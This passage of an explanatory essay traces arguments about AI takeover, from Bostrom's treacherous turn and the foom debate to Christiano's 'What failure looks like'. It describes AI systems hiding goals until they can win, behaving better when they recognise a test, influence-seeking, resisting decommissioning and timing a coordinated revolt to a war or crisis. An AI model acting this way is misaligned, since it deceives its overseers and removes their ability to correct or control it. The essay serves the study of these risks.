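|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Perfect behaviour |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Perfect behaviour |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A takeover attempt |

The goal is the same in every row, and only the odds change. A system that did not aim to take over would also have behaved perfectly in the first two generations. If the developer initially thought the two kinds of system were equally likely, that estimate should still be 50 per cent after two clean generations, because both kinds were certain to behave well, and more tests of the same sort would not help to tell them apart.

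A careless system, by contrast, might have a 50 per cent chance of misbehaving in each generation, whatever its chances of success. It would get through two generations unnoticed only one time in four. If the system must be either safe or careless in this way, a clean record over two generations should raise the developer's confidence that it is safe from 50 to 80 per cent. Testing works well on faults that appear at random. The treacherous turn is a problem because the fault appears only when the developer can no longer fix it.

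The result depends on how much the agent values cooperating. A government content with its position might value the status quo at 0.9, and would then refuse a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of success. This is roughly how Bostrom explains why states hold back. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a successor that has different goals, whatever it does, might value cooperation at close to 0. Even a 5 per cent chance of success would then seem worth taking, so the first generation of AIs would attempt a takeover and probably fail.

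A patient system might have the opposite reason to wait. If the second generation in the table can foresee the third, cooperating gives it a 60 per cent chance later, which makes a 20 per cent chance now look even worse. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* uses this point to criticise the usual takeover stories, which assume that a dangerous AI will move quickly. A machine that does not age could plan over periods that people rarely consider. On this view, the final seizure could still be abrupt, but it might follow decades of good service in which people came to rely on the system. The electricity network described earlier fails in a similar way.

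### Would weaker systems give themselves away?

The calculation assumes that the system knows its own chance of success, but a real system might not. If the first generation wrongly put its chance at 0.35, it would make an attempt that would almost certainly fail, and the developer would discover the hidden goal while it was still easy to deal with. Adamczewski's point about small steps in ability relies on such mistakes.

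Bostrom's story about the truck and the drone suggests, in reply, that people do see the early failures but draw the wrong lesson from them. They fix the failures they caught and build a more capable system. Training that punishes clumsy deception may produce a system that has stopped deceiving people, or one that deceives them only when it expects to succeed, and the two look alike from the outside.

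A developer who knew that the danger began at a particular level of ability could stop just short of it. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* shows why that level is hard to identify. In its simple grid world, an overseer can see when the AI has picked up a weapon and is pointing it at somebody. The real world has far too many possible actions to list, and no obvious sign marks the moment when the AI becomes able to do harm. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the forum LessWrong, adds that there may be more than one threshold, since the ability to take what it wants by force is separate from the ability to resist shutdown or a change to its goals.

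This reply works best if ability jumps. A system that goes from harmless to unbeatable in a week has no clumsy phase for anyone to notice. If the same change takes ten years and involves several companies, many systems would each have to judge their chances correctly and stay quiet, which would be hard for machines that still make ordinary mistakes. In that case, people seem more likely to get warnings. They might still ignore the warnings, as the people in Bostrom's story do, but that would be a failure of politics or business more than of testing.

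Developers can also try to provoke the turn early. In the example, a system that believed it had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding would act, even if its real chance was zero. A developer could therefore stage a false opportunity, such as an unguarded password or a monitoring program that appears to be switched off, and watch what the system does. This works only if the system can't tell the staged opportunity from a real one.

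### Models that notice they are being tested

In 2014 the idea that an AI might recognise a test was pure supposition, but researchers have since measured how well language models can tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Both people and models spotted tests more easily when the transcript showed an AI using tools to carry out a task than when it showed ordinary conversation.

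Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer and unawareness made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

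These results support two of the three premises of Bostrom's argument. Models can often distinguish a test from real use, and the difference affects how they behave. The experiments do not show the third premise, that a model has a stable goal and protects it by behaving well until it can win. A model could behave better under test for a simpler reason, for instance because many of its training examples called for careful conduct in scenarios that look like tests. The o3 model also wrote its suspicions where the researchers could read them, which a competent schemer would presumably avoid.

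If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use, whether or not it is planning anything. Developers face this problem even before anyone has settled what the model's goals are. The staged opportunities have the same weakness, because they must be realistic enough to fool the model, and they become harder to build as models get better at spotting them.

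### A rich economy with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom did not think a single AI was bound to take over. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on what could go wrong if no project gains a decisive lead and many AI systems compete in one economy. *Superintelligence 18*, another of the reading-group summaries, describes much the same danger as his 2004 paper. Competition would favour whichever artificial minds earned their wages most efficiently, whether or not they were conscious.

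The result could be a civilisation of enormous wealth and technical skill in which nobody is left to benefit. Bostrom called it "a Disneyland without children". This outcome does not require a treacherous turn, as every system might do exactly what its buyers paid for. Nor would a box prevent it, since people would choose to put such useful systems to work.

The passage is more about what would be lost than about how people would lose control. Bostrom asks whether anyone in that economy would have experiences worth having, and the answer could be no even if the last human owners had kept their legal rights throughout. Some people doubt that such a future would be bad. *Superintelligence 18* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thought others were too quick to find a world of copied human minds distasteful, and compared these critics to parents who disown their children for betraying the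 family's values. Bostrom took the danger seriously enough to give it a chapter in the same book as the treacherous turn.

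## The dispute over how fast AI would improve, 2008–2020

Bostrom's takeover story depends on one AI improving so quickly that it leaves everybody else behind. Between 2008 and 2020, several writers argued that slower progress, with many projects advancing together, was more likely. Their arguments removed much of the reason for treating the sudden account as the default, though they did not refute it.

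### Good's intelligence explosion

The case for a rapid takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then goes as follows:

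1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

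The second step follows from the definition, but the third depends on the recalcitrance term in Bostrom's equation. Suppose the machine's first successor is 20 per cent better, the next 10 per cent better than that, the next 5 per cent, and so on. No machine in the series would be as much as 50 per cent better than the original. Good also starts from a machine that far surpasses everybody. His argument does not settle how long people would live with machines just short of that level, or how many groups would own one.

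### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about how fast AI would improve. The book version, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), takes its title from "foom", their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool that would use its tools to build better tools, keep the best ones to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in much this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what computers could do long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s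 and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of tool builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had never improved the human brain, which did the inventing. Natural selection had produced cats and butterflies by a process that hardly changed, and people had produced science with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite itself would also improve its own ability to invent. He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI to stall below some threshold of ability and improve rapidly above it.

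Hanson believed growth had sped up three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he thought the pattern was a reason to watch for another speedup within a century. The next one might raise the world's growth rate a hundredfold or a thousandfold, over a transition of several years. But he doubted "locality", the idea that one project would capture the gains. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he described Yudkowsky's claim as being that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement might become able to take over the world in a weekend.

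Hanson's reasoning depends on a distinction between an AI's architecture, its most basic design, and its content, the many small parts that developers can add separately. If AIs improve mainly through better content, and developers share standards and trade with one another, the whole industry can grow very quickly without anyone getting far ahead. A single project could grow that quickly on its own only by finding a long run of architectural insights that nobody else had. Even twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He had seen no sign of such a run in AI research.

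Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was defending the easier of two claims, that no single AI would outrun the others. Even if he was right, Yudkowsky argued, AIs as a group could still outrun people, and if they had no concern for people they could agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system. Hanson replied that the AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by attacking people.

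That reply is weaker than the rest of Hanson's case, because human societies have often confiscated one group's property while protecting everyone else's, and AIs might be able to do the same. As early as 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people would keep their place among many AIs, even when they set aside the scenario of a single AI developed in a basement.

### Christiano's test

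In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made the dispute measurable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Bostrom had used "slow" only for much longer takeoffs, as AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out.

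Here are two invented economies, both starting with an output of 100.

| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 25% | 166 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 40% | 232 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 60% | 372 | 10% | 128 |
| 7 | 100% | 744 | 100% | 255 |

In the slow takeoff, output more than doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the fifth, before the one-year doubling in the seventh. In the fast takeoff, there is no earlier doubling. Both economies reach the one-year doubling at the same time, but just before it, the slow-takeoff economy is almost three times as large as the other. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff brings larger effects earlier. By the time the most powerful AI arrived, weaker AI would already have transformed the world, including its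 armies. The term "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes it because people will predictably take it to mean that advanced AI is further away.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed, as the table does. Someone who expects slower progress may also expect superintelligence later, in which case the large effects could be further from today too. This is a fair complaint about the slogan, but it doesn't affect the test.

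Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would change the world nearly as much. He thought someone would have AI that could increase output by 50 per cent in a year before anyone had AI that could double it, probably some years before. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this historical pattern.

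The best argument Christiano knew for a sudden jump was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A fairly small change in brains seems to separate animals with almost no technology from a species that went to the Moon. If the last AI before human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the next one would come as a shock. Christiano thought the comparison was weak because evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while developers would work hard to make every weaker AI useful. Self-improvement did not change his view, since the weaker AI would already be improving itself, only more slowly.

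World output is a rather crude measure of how fast AI improves. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI might have little effect on total output until AI makes up a large part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output and that amount grows twelvefold every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total output rises by 11 per cent in the first year and more than doubles in the second. This would count as fast by Christiano's test, although AI grew at the same rate throughout.

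The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people might pass a point of no return before economic growth accelerated at all. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, published later, distinguishes the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact grows. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the speed of improvement by how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, rather than by world output.

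### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler questioned another part of the classic picture in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly imagined a single machine with goals of its own. Drexler thought advanced AI could instead be many services, each doing a limited job, delivering the result and stopping. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design for faults, and a third might estimate the cost of building it.

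Good's feedback loop still operates in the world Drexler described. Some AI services help engineers develop better ones, so progress can become very fast, but the improvement happens across an industry rather than inside one machine. A service that designs bridges can work without a long-term plan, so there is no obvious reason to expect a treacherous turn from it. Drexler accepted that somebody could still build a dangerous agent. He argued that people could get superhuman abilities without building such agents, and could use AI services to defend themselves against any that were built.

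The main weakness in Drexler's picture is that customers may prefer a system that carries out a whole project without asking for instructions at each stage, and AI companies now sell such agents. Keeping to limited services would also do little to prevent a gradual handover, since the insurance company in the earlier example handed over control while buying only limited services.

### What was left without a jump

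In 2019, Tom Adamczewski documented the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, had dropped the assumption of a jump in AI ability, which *Superintelligence* relied on, but still thought that misaligned AI could lead to a future not shaped by human values. Others had turned to dangers that don't involve misalignment, such as misuse or a greater risk of war between major powers. Adamczewski wanted the field to establish which of these arguments motivated people.

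Some of the new concerns still depended on the old assumption. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* noted that fears of an arms race depend on people expecting sudden growth, because sudden growth is what would make moving first valuable.

Christiano rejected the sudden jump in capability but kept another part of the sudden account, the fear that AI might turn on people. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he doubted that recursive self-improvement deserved its large place in the debate. He expected people to make only a few big changes before their AIs were better placed to continue the work. He compared the task to breeding a very docile animal slightly smarter than a human, then working with it to breed the next one. He guessed that alignment failures made the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, but he called the number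 made up, and it left out most other dangers from AI. He still listed the treacherous turn among his reasons for concern.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the "brain in a box" scenario in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In that scenario, the world looks much as it does today until somebody switches on a system with roughly human abilities across the board. Garfinkel thought it more likely that people would encounter many partial and flawed systems first, and learn from them.

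Garfinkel also doubted that engineers would first make a machine extremely capable and only then discover that it had the wrong goal. In machine learning, capabilities and goals develop together. A cleaning robot that doesn't know what its owner values in a house will clean badly, and its makers will have to fix this before they can sell it. This argument works well for goals that make a product useless, but less well for an AI like the one Bostrom imagined, which pleases its sponsor for years because it has not yet thought of the electrodes. Garfinkel thought people had scrutinized the classic arguments too little, given how heavily they relied on them, but he did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe.

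It is hard to say how many people changed their minds in these years. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference that brought many of the field's researchers together, identifies at least six serious arguments for working on AI safety, any of which a person could believe without the rest. It raises the possibility that little had changed, because readers had misunderstood the first advocates or the advocates had overemphasised some of their beliefs. It does not treat this as the main explanation, and its author would have been surprised if any single explanation were.

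### Is a short lead enough?

Some writers had found a slower takeoff reassuring. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of the Future of Humanity Institute, thought it would probably produce a multipolar world, because commercial developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. They thought such a world would be less vulnerable to a treacherous turn or any other single failure, though they weren't sure it would be better overall. Licensing helps less here than competition does, as the electricity network example showed.

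In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo challenged the idea that gradual progress rules out domination by one actor. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Historically, a country thirty years ahead of its rivals in technology could sometimes dominate them. At that speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. A project might get that far ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Kokotajlo recognised that the argument would fail if secrets also leaked at least ten times faster.

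A few months later he decided that a key part of this argument was badly flawed. He still thought a slow takeoff could give somebody a decisive advantage, but he accepted that this was less likely if progress was spread more widely. Suppose, for example, that one firm does a tenth of the world's AI research, hides all of it, and can copy everything its rivals do. The rivals miss a tenth of each year's progress, so they fall about six weeks further behind each year. If the firm does half the research, they fall a full year further behind each year. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on how concentrated AI research is, which Christiano's test does not measure.

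The dispute remained unresolved. In a later exchange, Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at about 30 per cent.

### The record to late 2026

AI ability has grown very quickly since then, in many steps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since 2024 the figure had doubled about every 89 days, a seventeenfold increase in a year. Over the whole series since 2019 it had doubled about every 196 days, or grown less than fourfold a year. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and warned in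 May that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the best score on an index combining many tests rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's later figures show a fairly steady rise since. Progress on a single test can look much more abrupt. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. The foundation later reported scores of 30 per cent in July and 63 per cent in September. A government that needed a year to respond could not have done so during this six-month rise, although a weaker system did come first.

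These figures fit Christiano's expectation that useful but weaker systems would come before the most powerful ones. Hanson also looks right so far about locality. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first. But outsiders can compare only the models they can access, and a company may have a stronger one it has not released.

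Neither side's main prediction has been tested yet. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. Yudkowsky expected the explosion once AI did most of the work of improving AI, and people still direct that work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. If the share keeps rising, researchers will be able to see whether Good's third step holds, or whether shortages of computing power and slow experiments limit progress instead.

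A record of smooth progress may also be a poor guide to how a different kind of AI would improve. *Foom and doom 1* argues that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must identify a bottleneck that people can remove only slowly. It suggests that a new approach could replace today's language models and get from its first impressive results to superintelligence with very little extra work. In that case, the trend in language models would give little warning.

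## Christiano's "What failure looks like", 2019

If AI improves over several years and many companies use it, a lone machine is unlikely to escape from a laboratory into a world much like today's, but people could still lose control in other ways. Paul Christiano, who had argued for this kind of takeoff in 2018, described two of them in a short post, *What failure looks like* (2019).

Christiano begins with the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks failure will probably look different, and describes it in two parts. In Part I, society gets better at hitting measurable targets until human intentions no longer steer it. In Part II, some of the AI systems people depend on turn out to have been gathering influence for themselves, and human control ends abruptly. He calls the two endings a whimper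 and a bang, words Bostrom had used for his own categories in 2002.

Both parts assume that people have failed to solve intent alignment, though Christiano thought success more likely. In the comments under the post, he said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also assumed that people would use AI widely before anything went badly wrong. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

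### Better scores, worse results

Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals people can easily measure over short periods. For other goals, somebody has to understand why an action would lead to a good outcome. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send more of the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can try far more strategies than people can.

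A hypothetical police force shows why the number of strategies tried matters. The force judges itself by how many complaints it receives. Most strategies lower that number slightly or not at all, but one in a thousand lowers it dramatically by hiding complaints, for instance by making the form so tedious that people give up. The force tries strategies at random and keeps whichever gives the lowest number. If it tries *n* strategies, the chance that at least one hides complaints is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column adds inspectors who catch and reject nine in ten of the strategies that hide complaints.

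| Strategies tried | Chance of hiding complaints | Chance with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A police chief who tries ten ideas would probably never run into the problem, but a computer that tries 5,000 almost certainly will, even though nobody asked it to hide anything. The inspectors help a lot at first, but a search ten times as large cancels out their effect. A real police force could do better if, before the search starts, it forbade any change to the complaints form, but this only works for tricks that somebody has thought of.

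Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning obvious abuses. As the system becomes more complicated, this work also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then automate it, and the automated supervisor also pursues a measurable target.

In *What failure looks like*, the same thing happens across society. Companies at first profit from making things customers want, but later profit mostly from manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors grow rich on paper and try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have done so. Police forces create a false sense of security, and legislatures pass laws that seem to address real problems but make them harder to see. Christiano gives little evidence for these predictions beyond their resemblance to ordinary lobbying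 and corruption.

He also doubts that people would agree on when things had gone wrong. For a time they really would be getting richer, and well-informed people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Popular movements for reform might form, but their members would not know what to aim for. A country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily, like Butler's manufacturer who neglects the best machinery.

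The insurance company described at the beginning could lose control even if its software were intent-aligned. The systems in Part I, however, pursue a substitute for what people want, so Christiano's slow story is still about a failure of alignment, and solving intent alignment would prevent most of it. In 2021, he and Andrew Critch disagreed about whether the same is true of slow failures in general.

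### Systems that gather influence

Part II starts with AI training, which searches through an enormous number of possible ways to behave and keeps those that score well. Some of them may be influence-seeking, Christiano's term for behaviour that tends to increase a system's own control over resources and events, including military force. He gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as existing examples. An influence-seeking system that understands its situation will score well in training because scoring well gets it more influence, so developers can't use the score to tell it apart from a system that simply does its job.

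Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured because training changes a system gradually, so the system might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its training score. But if its conception of the goal is still imperfect when it reaches that level, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as improving that conception would. He concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible "by default". He also thinks it is possible, though less likely, that influence-seeking would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

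Once such systems are in use, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares attempts at suppression to an immune system, which works only while it has information the intruder lacks. When AI is more sophisticated than people, the immune system must also be AI, and its makers face the same problem with it.

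At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice, so that people consult them more. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company may disappear with the money, or a law enforcement system may seize resources to stop people from decommissioning it. People deal with these cases, but if they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

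Eventually people depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. The systems' incentives then change, because influence after the collapse matters more to them than staying on good terms with existing institutions. He expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems misbehave, which puts others into situations unlike anything in their training, and frightened people make the failures worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would share the world with powerful influence-seekers that they probably could not get rid of.

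Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which the leaders of a heavily automated army give an order and find that it has no effect. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated systems.

A later review on the page of *What failure looks like* describes Part II as the classic treacherous turn, but "piecemeal across Society in different systems". This description is accurate, and the systems don't need to escape confinement, because people have already deployed them throughout the economy.

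### The missing robot army

The journalist Dylan Matthews, writing about the post for Vox, took Part I to describe humans becoming irrelevant, which is a fair reading. He described Part II as a breakdown of society after which persuasive machines would keep giving advice that some people followed. A reader of his article could easily have concluded that nobody would need to fight.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing invited this mistake. Matthews had taken "influence" to mean influence over other people's opinions. Shulman thought the post implied that AI systems would eventually control or create the armed forces that mattered and use them to take everything from humanity. Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and that "influence" was probably misleading, though he still preferred it to "power". He also agreed that robot armies were important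 to Part II. He had played them down partly because he expected failure to come before an AI army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to lose than a straightforward war.

For Part I, Christiano did not expect killing to be a problem in the short term, because developers could train systems to take actions that would look acceptable to people on video, which killing would not. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about an AI that tampers with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering would involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could notice. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

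Christiano also conceded that Part I was misleading in one respect. It ends with human values as a minor force among many as civilisation spreads to the stars, which suggests a very long decline. He expected a robot takeover fairly soon after things went wrong, perhaps about a year later. He had concentrated on the earlier period, which an onlooker might barely notice, because he thought it was the last time anyone could do something useful.

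These exchanges help explain why a text that many readers took to be about slow failure ends with a sudden one. The contrast between "sudden" and "gradual" combines four questions, and Christiano departed from the sudden account on only two of them, the speed of AI progress and the number of actors. In Part II, people still abruptly lose control to machines that seek power. The slow growth of dependence helps explain this abrupt loss, because systems can fail everywhere at once only if people have already installed them everywhere.

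Ben Pace's summary of the discussion (2020) makes the same distinction, describing a gradual rise in capabilities followed by a turn that is "fairly sudden and binary". Pace labelled Part II "failure by enemy action", and several readers complained that the label sounded like people misusing AI. Another reader insisted that the systems in Part I are not narrow or passive tools either. A later survey of risk scenarios gave Part II its own entry, next to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* scenario, according to a discussion on Sam Clarke's Effective Altruism Forum page. People working on the subject evidently knew that the post described a takeover, even if the wider public mostly heard about the decline.

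The post is therefore weak evidence that the gradual account replaced the sudden one. Christiano no longer assumed a jump in AI ability, but he told both stories in the post and expected the two problems to interact. He explained in the comments that he was only describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, and that AI would bring many other risks. Wei Dai, another commenter, still worried that readers would remember a single vivid story as the main thing to fear from AI.

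### Would the systems turn together?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the ending of Part II. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another and prevent it. He compared them to world leaders. Humanity might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but this is very unlikely unless they have a way to coordinate and keep their promises to each other afterwards.

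Wei Dai suggested that the systems might gain influence faster or more surely through a catastrophe than by continuing to follow the rules. They might have reason to act because people could eventually organise to take their influence back. During the crisis they could seize human property, or desperate people might give them more power in the hope that they would help. Dai also thought that such a failure did not need much coordination among the systems, and pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became independent rulers. Ngo thought coordination was still the key issue. He found it hard to imagine coordination among systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy to imagine it among systems as powerful as countries.

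Christiano (2023) returned to this problem in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, and compared the situation to a coup or a revolt, in which joining makes sense only if enough others join. Both obedience and revolt are self-sustaining. While people seem to be in charge, each AI system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it rebels. If the systems expect a general revolt, they no longer have that reason to hold back.

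Suppose, as in the earlier treacherous turn example, that each system values continued cooperation at 0.3, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If the others stay loyal, a rebel might have a 1 per cent chance of success, so a system does better to cooperate. If most of the others rebel, the chance might be 80 per cent, and a system with the same goals does better to join them. Ngo's objection is strongest for a system that, like the contented government in the earlier example, values cooperation too highly to risk it even for an 80 per cent chance of success.

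A shock could turn the systems from cooperation to revolt. Suppose a takeover needs 40 of 100 systems in peacetime but only 10 during a war, when people are distracted and slower to respond. Twelve faulty systems would cause a nasty incident in peacetime but could be enough for a takeover during a war, and others might join as they saw people losing control. Christiano thought the systems might also signal to one another that it was time to revolt.

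The idea also requires many systems to share the same flaw, which Christiano thought could happen if developers built all the most capable systems in much the same way. He also worried about how developers would respond to a small failure. If they train a system never to repeat a minor act of sabotage, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn that sabotage succeeds only on a scale too large for anyone to correct. He rated these outcomes as fairly plausible, with chances in the tens of per cent, and thought that if the problem was real, laboratories would probably produce clear evidence of it in advance.

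The coup comparison answers part of Ngo's objection by showing how systems could turn against humans together without a binding agreement. It is less informative about what they would need to control. One reader reread the 2019 post for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it too vague to tell whether a takeover required control of armies or only of basic infrastructure, or how closely the systems would have to cooperate. The reader concluded that the scenario was less likely.

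### Could people still turn back?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that Part I would happen, because it seemed to him to assume that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now while AI gets better, even though people could use AI to improve their reasoning. Shulman thought, for a related reason, that the halfway state would not last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage, such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. If they had lost the ability to undo that damage, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

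This is a serious objection, but it depends on AI giving the right kind of help. One of Christiano's examples of the gap in Part I is the difference between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. An AI trained on people's ratings of its advice could make them more confident without making them wiser. Shah's argument works if people can check the advice, or if developers can train AI to give good advice even when people can't check it.

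Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why people would not simply reverse the decline. Since AI does not directly kill everybody in Part I, Clarke argued, the outcome is an existential catastrophe only if people become stuck with it. He gave five reasons why they might:

- Companies and governments that stop using AI fall behind those that continue, so nobody wants to stop alone.
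- Influential people who profit from the systems oppose regulation. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019.
- It is genuinely unclear whether the situation is bad, because most of the figures are improving.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and can't function without them.
- The systems themselves resist attempts to change them.

Clarke looked for precedents, such as climate change, where competition, lobbying and uncertainty have all slowed action. Another was farming, which arguably made most people's lives worse but fed more people, and whose adopters' descendants lost the skills of hunting and gathering. His closest case was the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation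 and war. Shah thought this was very close to how he expected such a failure to happen. The case fits Part II at least as well as Part I, since it begins with dependence on beneficial trade and ends with force.

Shah thought the main reasons people might get stuck were their dependence on the systems and resistance from them. Clarke had argued that cheating is easier to detect in human institutions, which are fairly easy to inspect, than in machine learning systems, which are opaque. For example, people eventually caught officers who manipulated figures in CompStat, the New York police's system for tracking crime. Shah replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so an institution might remain about as understandable as it is now if AI replaced individual workers. Clarke accepted that Part I looked more like AI replacing workers than replacing whole institutions,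 but he thought competition might push companies towards designs that nobody could understand.

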